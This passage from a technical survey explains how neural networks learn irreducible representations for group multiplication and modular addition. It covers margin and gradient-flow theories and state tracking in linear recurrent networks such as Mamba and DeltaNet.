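A ReLU network with ordinary L2 regularization, the penalty on squared weights, came close to the same result. Its neurons typically had about 90 percent of their power at one frequency, and the network used all the frequencies about equally. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* similarly reports that 512 ReLU neurons covered all 11 frequencies modulo 23. Changing the activation from quadratic to ReLU therefore makes each neuron's power less concentrated at one frequency but does not by itself remove frequencies from the network.

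Full coverage of the nontrivial irreps is weak evidence for margin maximization in particular. He et al. prove that, for commutative groups, randomly initialized neurons spread evenly over these irreps while the neurons' sizes are still fixed. In their training procedure, this happens before the stage that increases the margin.

### Why many networks use only a few irreps

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used only a few frequencies, three to eight according to McCracken and colleagues, and which ones they used varied with the random seed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that networks trained modulo 31 under two different learning rules both rely on a small set of frequencies. Neither result fits the theorem's prediction that networks use the full set of frequencies.

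Too little width can't explain the transformer result, since the theorem needs 448 neurons for p = 113 and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely had 512. Width may matter more for S_5, where the theorem needs 1,190 neurons and the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed had 128. But the sign and standard irreps, the pair that most of their networks learned, can reach 78 percent of the maximum margin with only 130 neurons, if they are combined in the best proportion in a quadratic network under the L_{2,3} norm. Width also affects how pure the neurons are, as McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies within neurons faded as networks became wider.

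The norm could make a larger difference. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the square of each neuron's size instead of the cube. In a quadratic network, halving a neuron's size divides its penalty by four but its contribution to the output by eight, so dividing a fixed total penalty among many neurons produces less total output. The table compares four quadratic networks for addition modulo 113 under both norms. The Fourier networks have eight neurons per frequency, all of equal size, and each margin is a percentage of the margin with all 56 frequencies under the same norm.

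| Network | Margin with cubes limited | Margin with squares limited |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 frequencies | 100% | 100% |
| The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network | 48% | 160% |
| One frequency | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Memorization of every pair | 13% | 1.7% |

When the sum of squared weights is limited, the five frequencies have a larger margin than the full set. A single circle has a smaller margin than memorization under either norm, so the advantage of Fourier features depends on combining several frequencies.

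This reasoning may also explain why, in McCracken and colleagues' experiments, trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies from nearly all to a handful. Without either addition, the signal passes through two layers of weights. Halving the weights in both layers divides both the logits and the L2 penalty by four, so using many frequencies does not increase the penalty needed for the same logits. With a third layer, halving all the weights divides the logits by eight but the penalty still only by four, which favours fewer frequencies. This argument compares only the best possible networks and leaves out attention, biases and the course of training. One test would be to train quadratic networks with ordinary weight decay for a long time and see whether they lose frequencies.

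This kind of optimum is compatible with variation between seeds. Multiplying the numbers by a constant permutes the frequencies, so a small optimal set has many equally good counterparts, and which one a network learns can depend on its starting weights. Under the L_{2,3} norm, however, a network can combine these sets without reducing the margin, and the theorem shows that every optimum includes all the frequencies.

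Training may also stop before it reaches an optimum. Nanda and colleagues' main network had a loss close to zero with five frequencies, so adding more could barely lower it. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more frequencies had larger average margins, but a few frequencies already give a sizeable margin. The theorems also assume a vanishing regularization penalty and training on all the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used substantial weight decay and trained on 30 percent of the pairs.

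### The order of learning

Two networks can reach the same maximum-margin solution along different paths, so the margin theorems can't predict which irrep a network learns first or how long grokking takes. Marchetti and colleagues find that a two-layer quadratic network learns irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group.

Margin maximization also doesn't determine what happens to an individual neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* studies why weight decay suppresses some neurons while others develop a dominant frequency. A wide maximum-margin network can contain both kinds. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), each irrep is a local maximum of the energy function that describes feature learning. Depending on its starting point, a neuron can therefore settle on an irrep that the best network would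 not use.

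## How gradient descent picks irreducible representations

The margin theorems identify the best network for a task, but gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most proofs are for gradient flow, the limit in which these steps become infinitely small.

Two papers from 2026 study this process for group multiplication. He et al. prove that almost every random start leads a neuron to a single irrep, and they find more neurons on high-dimensional irreps. Marchetti et al. derive the order in which a network learns the irreps, and in their theory low-dimensional ones tend to come first.

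### An energy that couples three lists of weights

The network that He and colleagues study is nearly the same as the quadratic network in the margin theorems. For inputs a and b, each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)²·w_c times a scale factor to the logit of answer c. In the first stage of training, the scale factor stays fixed at a small value and the vectors u, v and w each keep length 1, so only their directions change.

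Because the scale factors are small, all logits stay near zero and the network gives every answer almost the same probability. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the average logit. This approximate loss has a separate term for each neuron, so each neuron trains independently of the others.

Expanding the square gives u_a² + 2u_a·v_b + v_b². The term u_a² has no effect on the approximate loss, because for a fixed a the product ab takes every value once as b varies, so the correct answers get the same total as the average. The same holds for v_b². Only the product u_a·v_b remains, and the group Fourier transform turns its contribution into an energy with one term per nontrivial irrep:

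E = Σ d·tr(ŵ(ρ)† v̂(ρ) û(ρ)),

where d is the dimension of ρ. Gradient flow on the approximate loss increases this energy as steeply as possible while keeping the three lists at length 1.

When all errors have equal weight, the energy is proportional to the average margin of a single neuron, which Morwani and colleagues maximize. For S_3, the energy is highest at the sign irrep, but gradient flow doesn't lead every neuron there because the triangle irrep has its own local maxima.

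### How one irrep outgrows the others

Each term in the energy multiplies coefficients from a single irrep. In the simplest case, the three coefficient matrices of every irrep are aligned and have the same singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The energy is then the sum of d·σ³ over all singular values σ, while the fixed length of the weights keeps the sum of d·σ² constant. Because the energy cubes the singular values, it is larger when the weights are concentrated in a few large ones than when they are spread over many small ones, as was the case for the margin.

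This concentration follows from the equation for the flow, in which each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ² − cσ, with c the same for all singular values at a given moment. The logarithm of the ratio between two singular values therefore changes at a rate proportional to their difference. If one starts slightly larger, the ratio grows, and it grows faster as the difference widens.

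This competition occurs both between irreps and between directions within an irrep, so it leaves a single irrep (plus its conjugate, if distinct) and a coefficient matrix of rank one.

A general random start has neither aligned matrices nor equal singular values, so the proof has to rule out every other equilibrium where the flow could stop. He and colleagues sort these equilibria by energy. At each irrep, the differences in squared size between the three matrices all scale by a common factor, which grows as long as the energy is negative. The weights have fixed length, so these differences can't grow without limit. The flow can therefore end at negative energy only if the differences are exactly zero at the start, which has probability zero for a random start. The same argument excludes neurons that keep only the trivial irrep.

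The remaining unwanted equilibria include equal splits between irreps and coefficient matrices of rank above one. At each of them, the energy curves upwards in at least one direction. The starting points that lead to such an equilibrium form a lower-dimensional set, which again has probability zero. All other neurons end up with positive energy, a single irrep and rank-one coefficients.

### What the rank-one coefficients compute

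For a real irrep, rank one and alignment mean that three unit vectors p, q and r describe the whole neuron. Apart from constant factors, its weights are

- u_a = pᵀρ(a)q
- v_b = qᵀρ(b)r
- w_c = pᵀρ(c)r

The product u_a·v_b is one term in the matrix product ρ(a)ρ(b). Summing such terms over d perpendicular choices of q gives pᵀρ(ab)r, a complete entry of ρ(ab). Multiplying by w_c and summing over perpendicular choices of p and r as well then gives the character χ(abc⁻¹). Neurons that square their input can therefore multiply matrices and produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, provided other neurons cancel the squares u_a² and v_b².

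The theorem also gives a reason why each neuron that Stander and colleagues examined contained only one irrep, but not why those neurons were constant on cosets. To be constant on cosets, a neuron would need its vectors p, q and r to include points with large stabilizers, such as the corners of the simplex for S_5. The energy is the same for all unit vectors, so it doesn't favor these points. For example, in the triangle irrep of S_3, a neuron that reads positions on an irregular hexagon has as much energy as one that reads the corners of the triangle.

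The energy also doesn't explain why neurons would share the vector q, as all the neurons of an irrep did in many of the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. Neurons that train independently from random starts would end up with different values of q. Both the cosets and the shared q probably depend on something outside this theory, such as the ReLU, weight decay or interactions between neurons later in training.

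### Commutative groups and the extra peaks

For commutative groups, He and colleagues also describe the network as a whole. They assume that both inputs use the same weights (u = v) and that no nontrivial irrep is real, which means that the group has an odd number of elements. Every nontrivial irrep is then equally likely to survive in a given neuron, and the phase of the neuron's wave is uniformly random. In their experiment on Z_3 × Z_5, which is isomorphic to Z_15, 1,024 neurons spread almost evenly over the seven conjugate pairs, or about 146 neurons per pair.

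Averaging over many such neurons gives a simple formula for the logits. In additive notation, apart from a constant and an overall factor, the logit of answer c is

2·[c = a + b] + [c = 2a] + [c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. For 4 + 9 modulo 15, the correct answer 13 scores 2, the doubled inputs 8 and 3 score 1 each, and all other answers score 0. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator" because a perfect one would have a single peak.

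The extra peaks come from the squares u_a² and v_b². Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and with shared weights the result's phase matches that of the output weights, so the squares add up across neurons instead of cancelling. At a single frequency, the three peaks sum to 4·cos²(w_k(a−b)/2)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This is the Pizza formula, except that the midpoint's distance from the centre is squared, as expected when a quadratic activation replaces a ReLU.

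The Pizza's weakness reappears for groups with an even number of elements. Modulo 12, doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2, so the two smaller peaks would combine into one of height 2 and tie with the peak at the correct answer, 1 + 7 = 8. The theorem avoids this case by excluding real irreps, which also rules out the bitwise exclusive-or of two bit strings, a common test problem whose irreps are all real.

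He et al. give the same formula for networks in which the two inputs have separate weights, but their own experiments show that the two phases are independent in these networks. Independent phases make the squares average to zero, so only the correct peak should remain, for the same reason that independent phases turn the Pizza formula into the Clock formula in ReLU networks.

After the first stage, the network gives the correct answer the highest logit, but all logits are still small. The second stage freezes the directions and trains only the scale factors. If all neurons share one scale factor, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of training time, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to training time. On this account, the features form while the loss is nearly flat, before it visibly drops.

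### Tests on two non-commutative groups

Commutative groups have only one-dimensional irreps, and symmetric groups have only real ones. To test the theorem on irreps that are neither one-dimensional nor real, He and colleagues used C_7⋊C_3, a group of 21 elements generated by x of order seven and y of order three, with yxy⁻¹ = x². Besides the trivial irrep, this group has a complex-conjugate pair of one-dimensional irreps and a complex-conjugate pair of three-dimensional irreps.

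The network reached perfect accuracy. The paper shows the coefficients of 20 neurons, each of which used a single conjugate pair. During training, the alignment score between the coefficient matrices rose towards 1, and the ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value fell towards 0.

In a wide network trained on S_4, whose nontrivial irreps have dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 3, more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional irreps. This is the opposite of what the energy alone would suggest. The highest energy a neuron can reach is proportional to 1/√d for a real irrep and 1/√(2d) for a conjugate pair. (The paper also states this scaling as d^(−3/2), which doesn't follow from its own bound.)

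He and colleagues attribute the result to the random initial weights. For an irrep of dimension d, a random list of weights has a d × d coefficient matrix whose expected squared size is proportional to d. Higher-dimensional irreps therefore start with larger coefficient matrices, and the competition amplifies the difference.

Since only one direction survives, the largest singular value is a better guide than the size of the whole matrix. For real irreps, it also tends to increase with d, but it levels off at about twice the typical size of a one-dimensional coefficient. The growth law σ² − cσ does not depend on the dimension, so the higher energy a neuron could eventually reach in an irrep does not affect which irrep it learns. The theory does not yet give the exact proportions for a network on S_4.

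This account does make one exact prediction for the permutation groups. If two irreps have the same dimension and are both real, exchanging their coefficients changes neither the energy nor the distribution of random starts so, apart from chance, equal numbers of neurons should settle on each. In S_5, the standard irrep should therefore be no more common than the sign-standard, but Chughtai and colleagues found it more often. Their networks used ReLUs, so the ρ-sets of Wu and colleagues, with which the standard irrep needs fewer neurons, remain a better explanation of that difference.

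### The limits of the theorem

The proof uses the complete multiplication table as training data, so it doesn't cover generalization to unseen products or grokking. It also relies on the quadratic activation to remove terms that depend on only one input, and the logits must stay small. The approximate flow can stay as close to the true flow as desired for any fixed training time, but the theorem describes what the approximate flow does as time goes to infinity.

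The result on perfect accuracy covers only commutative groups without real irreps, and the accuracy for C_7⋊C_3 is an experimental finding. Even for commutative groups, the claim that the largest starting coefficient survives is proved only when the phases are already aligned and the input and output coefficients start at equal sizes. He et al. prove fast phase alignment separately, for a neuron that already contains a single irrep. In a real run, alignment and selection happen at the same time, so the coefficient that starts largest could be overtaken if its phases are badly aligned.

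### Learning irreps one at a time

Marchetti and colleagues let the sizes of the neurons change together with their directions. Their network multiplies a sequence of k group elements, each encoded by its action on a fixed vector x. It uses a polynomial activation of degree k and a squared-error loss, and all weights start extremely close to zero.

Alternating gradient flow describes how two-layer networks learn when their weights start very small. Most neurons are dormant at first, meaning they are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron slowly turns towards a direction that matches the remaining error, and its utility measures how good the match is. Once the neuron is aligned, the time it takes to grow large is inversely proportional to its utility, so the neurons with the highest utility become active first.

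The active neurons then quickly reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, which in turn changes the utility of every dormant neuron. The process repeats, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

For group multiplication, the irrep with the highest utility at each step is the unlearned one that maximizes

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest singular value of the encoding's Fourier coefficient, d is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. The power k + 1 arises because the encoding enters once for each of the k inputs and once for the target. The denominator comes from dividing a fixed total weight among k + 1 lists, whose coefficients must be smaller when the irrep has a higher dimension.

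With one-hot inputs that have had their average subtracted, the numerator is 1 for every nontrivial irrep, so only the dimension and C matter. Among real irreps, the advantage of a one-dimensional irrep over a four-dimensional one is 4^((k−1)/2) for k inputs, which is 2 for two inputs, 4 for three, 8 for four and 16 for five.

Another encoding can reverse this order. With two inputs, the four-dimensional irrep comes first if its ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is more than 26 percent larger than that of the one-dimensional irrep, because 1.26³ is about 2. With five inputs, the threshold is about 59 percent. The order of learning therefore depends on the group, the encoding and the sequence length.

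Learning an irrep with high utility may remove little of the error. With one-hot inputs, a real irrep of dimension d accounts for a share d²/(|G| − 1) of the initial loss. For S_5, the sign irrep has the highest utility but accounts for less than 1 percent of the loss, while the six-dimensional irrep accounts for 30 percent and comes last. Utility measures what a single neuron of a given size can contribute, and a high-dimensional irrep needs many neurons working together.

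### Evidence for the order

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on several groups and saw the irreps appear one at a time, in the predicted order. To make the steps easy to see, they had designed many of the encodings so that the irreps differed clearly in strength, often giving the low-dimensional ones more power. These experiments confirm that the encoding controls the order, but they are a weak test of the effect of dimension.

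The experiments on D_3 (the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, isomorphic to S_3) test that effect more directly because they use centred one-hot inputs. For sequences of two to five elements, the network learned the one-dimensional sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the delay between them grew with sequence length. The formula gives the sign irrep an advantage of 1.4 for two elements and 4 for five. The initial weight scale also changed from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻³ across these runs, which affects how long each plateau lasts. The ratio of the two learning times would be a cleaner test than the delay.

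The theory identifies the irrep with the highest possible utility but doesn't prove that any neuron will reach that maximum. It also assumes without proof that a whole group of neurons aligned with that irrep becomes active at once and stays aligned while the loss falls. The experiments support this assumption.

Finally, the theorem requires every irrep to have a different score, and one-hot inputs violate this condition for many groups. Modulo an odd prime, all frequencies tie, so the formula doesn't determine which one a network learns first. The standard and sign-standard irreps of S_5 tie as well.

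Marchetti and colleagues suggest that their result establishes a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had looked for, in which all networks learn irreps in order from low to high dimension. They argue that this order was hard to see in the earlier experiments because the effect is small for two inputs. The scores for S_5 partly support this. They are 1 for the sign irrep, 0.50 for the two four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. The sign irrep appeared frequently, which fits this order, but the gap between the last two scores is too small to explain why the six-dimensional irrep never appeared while the five-dimensional ones sometimes did.

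### Why the two results are compatible

The two theories address different questions about nearly the same function. For two one-hot inputs, a neuron's utility before the network has learned anything equals He and colleagues' energy, up to a constant. In both papers, the function's maximum in each irrep is proportional to 1/√(C·d).

| | He and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
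| Inputs | Two one-hot vectors | k vectors from any suitable encoding |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, based on the probability of the correct answer | Squared error |
| Start | Lists of length 1, small fixed scale factor | All weights close to zero |
| Neuron size while features form | Fixed | Free to grow |
| Quantity measured | Share of neurons that settle on each irrep | Order in which irreps enter the output |

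Within a neuron, the random initialization largely determines which irreducible representation (irrep) survives, and it favours high-dimensional ones. Once neurons have each settled on an irrep, those with low-dimensional irreps have more energy and so grow faster. Experiments that hold the neurons' sizes fixed hide this difference in growth, because no neuron can outgrow the others. A plot of the order in which irreps enter the output doesn't show the initial bias towards high dimensions, because a few fast-growing neurons are enough to produce an early step.

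A single network can therefore show both patterns. In a network on S_4 that starts from tiny weights, most neurons should turn towards the two three-dimensional irreps. The few neurons that turn towards the sign irrep should become active first, about 1.7 times as fast as those on the three-dimensional irreps, but remove only about 4 percent of the loss. The neurons on the three-dimensional irreps should become active last and remove 78 percent. One could test this by recording the irrep of every neuron, including the dormant ones, during a run in which the loss falls in steps.

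The loss function affects whether a network eventually learns every irrep or only the ones it learns first. With squared error, every unlearned irrep leaves some error, so training still pushes a sufficiently wide network to learn them all. Cross-entropy can fall close to zero once a few irreps separate the correct answer from the others, and the gradient for learning the remaining irreps then almost disappears. The irreps learned first could therefore be the only ones learned. Neither paper proves this, since He and colleagues analyze cross-entropy only while the logits are small.

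### Learning from part of the table

Neither theory covers the usual grokking experiment, in which the network is trained on only some of the products. Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* addresses this case and divides the training of a two-layer network with squared error into three stages.

In the first stage, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features, which barely change. The hidden layer learns only from the error signal that the output layer passes back. This signal is briefly strong, then shrinks to a level roughly proportional to the weight decay. Without weight decay, it fades away once the output layer has memorized the data, and the hidden layer stops learning.

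Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, using networks with 2,048 neurons trained on 40 percent of the pairs. In results averaged over 15 seeds, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Starting the output weights at exactly zero removes the random noise from the early signal. In his experiments, this sped up feature learning, by up to a factor of ten in deeper networks.

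In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns independently by increasing an energy that measures how strongly its activity varies with the correct answer. With the complete table and a quadratic activation, Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy lies in one real irrep or one conjugate pair. The energy at the maximum is proportional to 1/d for a real irrep and half that for a conjugate pair. This factor of one half is the square of the corresponding factor in the other two theories. A linear activation would leave a single maximum, so the neurons need the nonlinearity to learn different irreps.

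The amount of data matters because it changes the shape of this energy. With the complete table modulo 71, a single-frequency neuron has about 36 times the energy of a neuron that puts all its weight on one pair of numbers. This advantage shrinks when the training set contains fewer pairs, because the single-frequency neuron gets its energy from the consistent contributions of many pairs, while the other neuron's response depends only on the pair it memorized.

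The network generalizes when it has enough training data for the local maxima at the irreps to remain. With too little data, the local maxima no longer correspond to features that work on new pairs. Tian derives how many training pairs are needed to keep the irreps' maxima stable, and reports that this number fits the observed boundary between generalization and memorization.

In the third stage, the neurons begin to interact. Neurons with similar activity push one another apart, and the error signal shifts towards features the network still lacks. This is similar to alternating gradient flow, in which each newly learned irrep changes the utility of the others. These interactions could correct a poor distribution of irreps left by the random initialization. Tian's earlier *Composing global optimizers to reasoning tasks via algebraic objects in neural nets* (2024) takes a more algebraic approach.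 Marchetti and colleagues group it with explanations based on gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions.

### Which irreps remain after training

Levine poses an open problem about which irreps a network learns. Given a finite group and a network with one hidden layer, the problem is to find the probability of each set of irreps after training with cross-entropy and weight decay, as a function of the network's width and the strength of the decay.

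In the simpler case of commutative groups without nontrivial real irreps, He and colleagues find that each neuron is equally likely to learn any nontrivial irrep before weight decay matters, so a wide network should contain them all. This agrees with McCracken and colleagues' results for networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, but Nanda and colleagues found only a handful of frequencies in their transformers.

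All the neurons in those transformers share a trainable embedding. A frequency that is weak in the embedding is weak for every neuron, so the neurons' frequencies are no longer independent of one another. Weight decay can also favour fewer frequencies, and it continues to act after the network has fitted the training data. A solution to Levine's problem would have to account for weight decay, and an explanation of the transformers would also have to account for the shared embedding.

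## Tracking state through long sequences of group and semigroup actions

State tracking means working out what state a system is in after a long sequence of moves. If the moves are group elements g_1, g_2, …, g_k, the answer is their product, and researchers usually ask for it after every move. If some moves flip a light switch, tracking its two states means computing parity, and the group is Z_2. If each move turns a clock hand by some number of hours, the group is Z_12. If the moves shuffle five cups, the group is S_5, which has 120 states, and it is the only one of the three where the order of the moves matters.

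Most of the networks discussed so far multiply two elements. Longer sequences raise the questions of how a network can reuse one multiplication many times and whether its architecture can implement the irreps it would need.

### Width and depth

A network with one hidden layer has to combine all k moves at once. In the network that Marchetti and colleagues analyze, each hidden neuron adds one number per move and applies a polynomial of degree k to the sum. Expanding the polynomial gives many terms, but only the product of all k numbers is useful, as with two elements.

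Other neurons must therefore cancel the useless terms. For two moves, two neurons are enough, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. For k moves, this takes one neuron for each pattern of plus and minus signs, or 2^k in total, and half as many if the activation is a pure power. No sum of fewer than 2^(k−1) kth powers equals a product of k variables, so the number of neurons must grow exponentially with k.

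Larger irreps add to the cost. Each entry in a product of k matrices of size n is a sum of n^(k−1) terms, and there are n² entries, so the network needs n^(k+1) such products. Irreps that are not real need up to k + 1 copies with different phases. The width that suffices is

H ≥ (k + 1) · 2^k · Σ n^(k+1),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps and counts each conjugate pair once.

| Moves | Parity | 12-hour clock | S_5 |
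|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 72 | 7,140 |
| 3 | 32 | 192 | 97,888 |
| 5 | 192 | 1,152 | 16.5 million |
| 10 | 11,264 | 67,584 | 5.3 trillion |

Smaller networks are sometimes enough. For S_5, the factor k + 1 is unnecessary because all irreps are real, and a pure power halves the number of sign patterns. These changes reduce the width for two moves to 1,190 neurons, the same number as in the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues, but the width still grows exponentially with k.

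Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 two-layer networks on cyclic groups with 2 to 22 elements, using sequences of two to six moves and up to 378 neurons. The width needed for perfect learning grew roughly as the formula predicts, and somewhat narrower networks often learned partial solutions with low loss. For six moves, the formula requires at least 224 neurons, and even the widest networks had enough neurons only for groups of two or three elements.

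Depth avoids this growth because multiplication is associative, so a network can multiply the moves in pairs. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activations back into itself after each move. It repeatedly applies a two-layer network that multiplies two elements, using each output as the first input of the next multiplication. The same neurons work for a sequence of any length, and their number grows at most in proportion to |G|^(3/2).

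The matrix that carries the hidden activations from one step to the next connects only neurons of the same irrep (or conjugate pair). A neuron that writes one irrep and a neuron that reads an unrelated one have perpendicular weights, so the connection between them is zero. The network therefore runs a separate multiplication for each irrep.

A deep feedforward network can arrange the same multiplications in a tree, multiplying neighbouring moves in the first layer, neighbouring products in the second, and so on. For 128 moves, it needs seven layers, whereas the recurrent network needs 127 steps. The tree also keeps the irreps separate, but its first layer must contain 64 copies of the multiplication circuit.

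Marchetti and colleagues call these results "constructive rather than dynamical" because the results show that efficient networks exist but don't prove that gradient descent finds them. The researchers also trained recurrent networks on C_n × C_n, the group of pairs of clock positions. The irreps appeared one at a time, and the matrix applied between steps became approximately block-diagonal, with one block per irrep, as in the construction. That group is commutative, so the experiment doesn't test whether training also finds the larger blocks that S_5 would require.

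### Transition matrices as representations

Linear recurrent networks give a clearer view of the role of irreps. Researchers developed them as an alternative to transformers, because their cost grows only in proportion to the length of a text. Each layer updates its state h by the rule

h_i = A(x_i)h_{i−1} + B(x_i),

where the transition matrix A and the vector B depend on the current input x_i.

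Suppose that such a layer stores one vector for each state of the system, and that every move permutes these vectors. Every move then leaves their average fixed. If we measure the state from this average, B drops out and each move multiplies the state by A. On the space spanned by the vectors measured this way, the transition matrices must therefore compose as the moves do, so they form a representation of the group. Any restriction on A thus restricts which irreps the layer can use.

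In Mamba, a widely used linear recurrent network, the transition matrix A is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Repeatedly applying any element of a finite group eventually returns the system to its starting state, so some power of each entry used to track the group must equal 1. The only such number between 0 and 1 is 1, so a single Mamba layer of this kind can represent only the trivial irrep.

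*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result. With finite precision, no fixed number of linear recurrent layers can compute parity for sequences of every length if all the eigenvalues of the transition matrices are real and nonnegative. When every input flips the parity, the state of such a layer either grows without limit or settles to a fixed value, while the correct answer keeps alternating. The layer could instead count the flips and leave a later step to check whether the count is even, but the count would eventually exceed the available precision.

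One remedy is to let the eigenvalues range from −1 to 1. If a flip sets A = −1 and B = 1, the state alternates between 0 and 1. Its difference from the average, ½, alternates between −½ and ½, so each flip multiplies that difference by −1, as in the sign irrep of Z_2.

Negative eigenvalues are still not enough to count modulo 3, which needs a rotation by 120 degrees and therefore complex eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo m requires a product of transition matrices with a non-real eigenvalue, unless m is a power of two, in which case each layer can track one binary digit of the count.

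Complex entries would allow a diagonal layer to perform rotations, but diagonal matrices always commute, so the layer can contain only one-dimensional irreps. For S_3, these are the trivial and sign irreps, which do not depend on the order in which permutations are applied.

DeltaNet has a less restrictive transition matrix, A = I − βkkᵀ, where the unit vector k and the number β depend on the input. This matrix leaves the state unchanged at β = 0, deletes the part of the state along k at β = 1, and reflects that part at β = 2. The original network keeps β below 1, and Grazzi and colleagues proposed extending the range to 2.

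They trained these networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect answers.

| Network | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
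| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The results fit the theory closely. Both networks solve parity when given negative eigenvalues, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices need not commute, comes close to solving modular arithmetic.

### Counting reflections

A swap of two objects is a reflection in the standard irrep of S_5, so one DeltaNet layer should be able to track the five cups if each move swaps at most two. Grazzi and colleagues found that a single layer with the extended range learns this task. With the original range, even five layers barely generalized beyond the training length.

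When the moves could be any of the 120 permutations of five elements, none of the networks tested could answer whole sequences correctly by length 30, although they had trained on sequences of length 32. Spreading each permutation over four input symbols helped, because the layer could then apply four reflections per permutation. With this encoding, a five-layer DeltaNet with the extended range worked well up to about 200 symbols, or 50 permutations.

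*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into the architecture by applying several such matrices for each input. Grazzi and colleagues proved that m − 1 reflections are enough for any permutation that moves m objects. Siems and colleagues trained single-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 moves and tested them on up to 512. The networks needed fewer reflections for two of the groups than the theorem suggests.

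| Group | Reflections in the theorem | Reflections needed in practice | Suitable irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 2 | 2 | Symmetries of a triangle |
| S_4 | 3 | 2 | Rotations of a cube |
| A_5 | 4 | 2 | Rotations of an icosahedron |
| S_5 | 4 | 4 | Standard |

The theorem starts from permutation matrices, but another representation of the same group may need fewer reflections. Siems and colleagues point out that S_4 and A_5 can be written as rotations of three-dimensional space, which need at most two reflections each. Changing the representation does not reduce the number for S_5. An orthogonal matrix requires as many reflections as it has eigenvalues other than 1, and a five-cycle has four such eigenvalues in every irrep of S_5 with more than one dimension.

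To test whether a trained network used rotations for S_4, Siems and colleagues recorded β for all 24 permutations. In one head, both values of β were close to 2 for every permutation, so each permutation applied two reflections. Three principal components explained over 95 percent of the variance in that head's vectors k, which means the reflections took place in a nearly three-dimensional space.

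These measurements also indicate which irrep the network uses. S_4 has two irreps of dimension three. In the standard one, a swap is a single reflection and has determinant −1, but the product of two reflections always has determinant 1. So if the head contains a three-dimensional irrep, it must be the other one, the rotations of a cube. Comparing the head's matrices with those of this irrep, product by product, would be a more complete test. Even so, the measurements are direct evidence from a trained sequence model for an irrep of more than one dimension.

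A learned representation of this kind is only approximate, because a sigmoid function sets β and never reaches its maximum. If β is 1.99 instead of 2, each reflection multiplies the reflected part by −0.99. The difference between the two states of a switch would shrink to 28 percent of its original size after 128 flips, and to less than 1 percent after 512. A model with such errors can be perfectly accurate at the training length and still fail on longer sequences.

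Adding layers also increases expressive power. Siems and colleagues prove that two DeltaNet layers can track any dihedral group with one reflection per move. The first layer records whether the numbers of rotations and reflections so far are even or odd, and the second uses this to choose its next reflection, so that pairs of reflections produce the rotations. In training, however, two layers did poorly even on the dihedral group S_3, and the network needed three.

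### Solvable groups and shortcuts

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers. For some groups, it can avoid multiplying the moves one by one even though their order matters.

S_3 shows how this works. Let r be a 3-cycle and s a swap, so that every move can be written as r^a s^b, with a from 0 to 2 and b equal to 0 or 1. Moving an r past an s reverses it, because sr = r⁻¹s. The product of many moves is therefore r to the power

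a_1 + (−1)^(b_1) · a_2 + (−1)^(b_1+b_2) · a_3 + …,

followed by s to the power b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + …. A network can first compute the parity of the swaps before each move, then use it to choose the sign of each a, and finally add everything up modulo 3. For the moves r, s, r, the power of r is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and there is one swap, so the result is s. Each stage only adds numbers, and addition can be done in any order.

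A group is solvable if one can break it down in this way into a chain of commutative groups. S_3 breaks down into Z_2 and Z_3, and S_4 into Z_2, Z_3 and Z_2 × Z_2. For S_5, the first step separates the sign from the even permutations, A_5, and then the process stops. The only one-dimensional irrep of A_5 is the trivial one, so no sum of numbers assigned to the elements, modulo any integer, determines part of their product.

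In 2022, Liu and colleagues proved that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states according to its inputs. For solvable automata, constant depth is enough if the network is wider. Marchetti and colleagues, who summarize this result, note that the logarithmic-depth construction is essentially the same as their tree construction. They leave open when training would favour the constant-depth shortcuts over the tree or step-by-step multiplication. Grazzi and colleagues add that the shortcuts transformers learn don't extend to sequences of arbitrary length.

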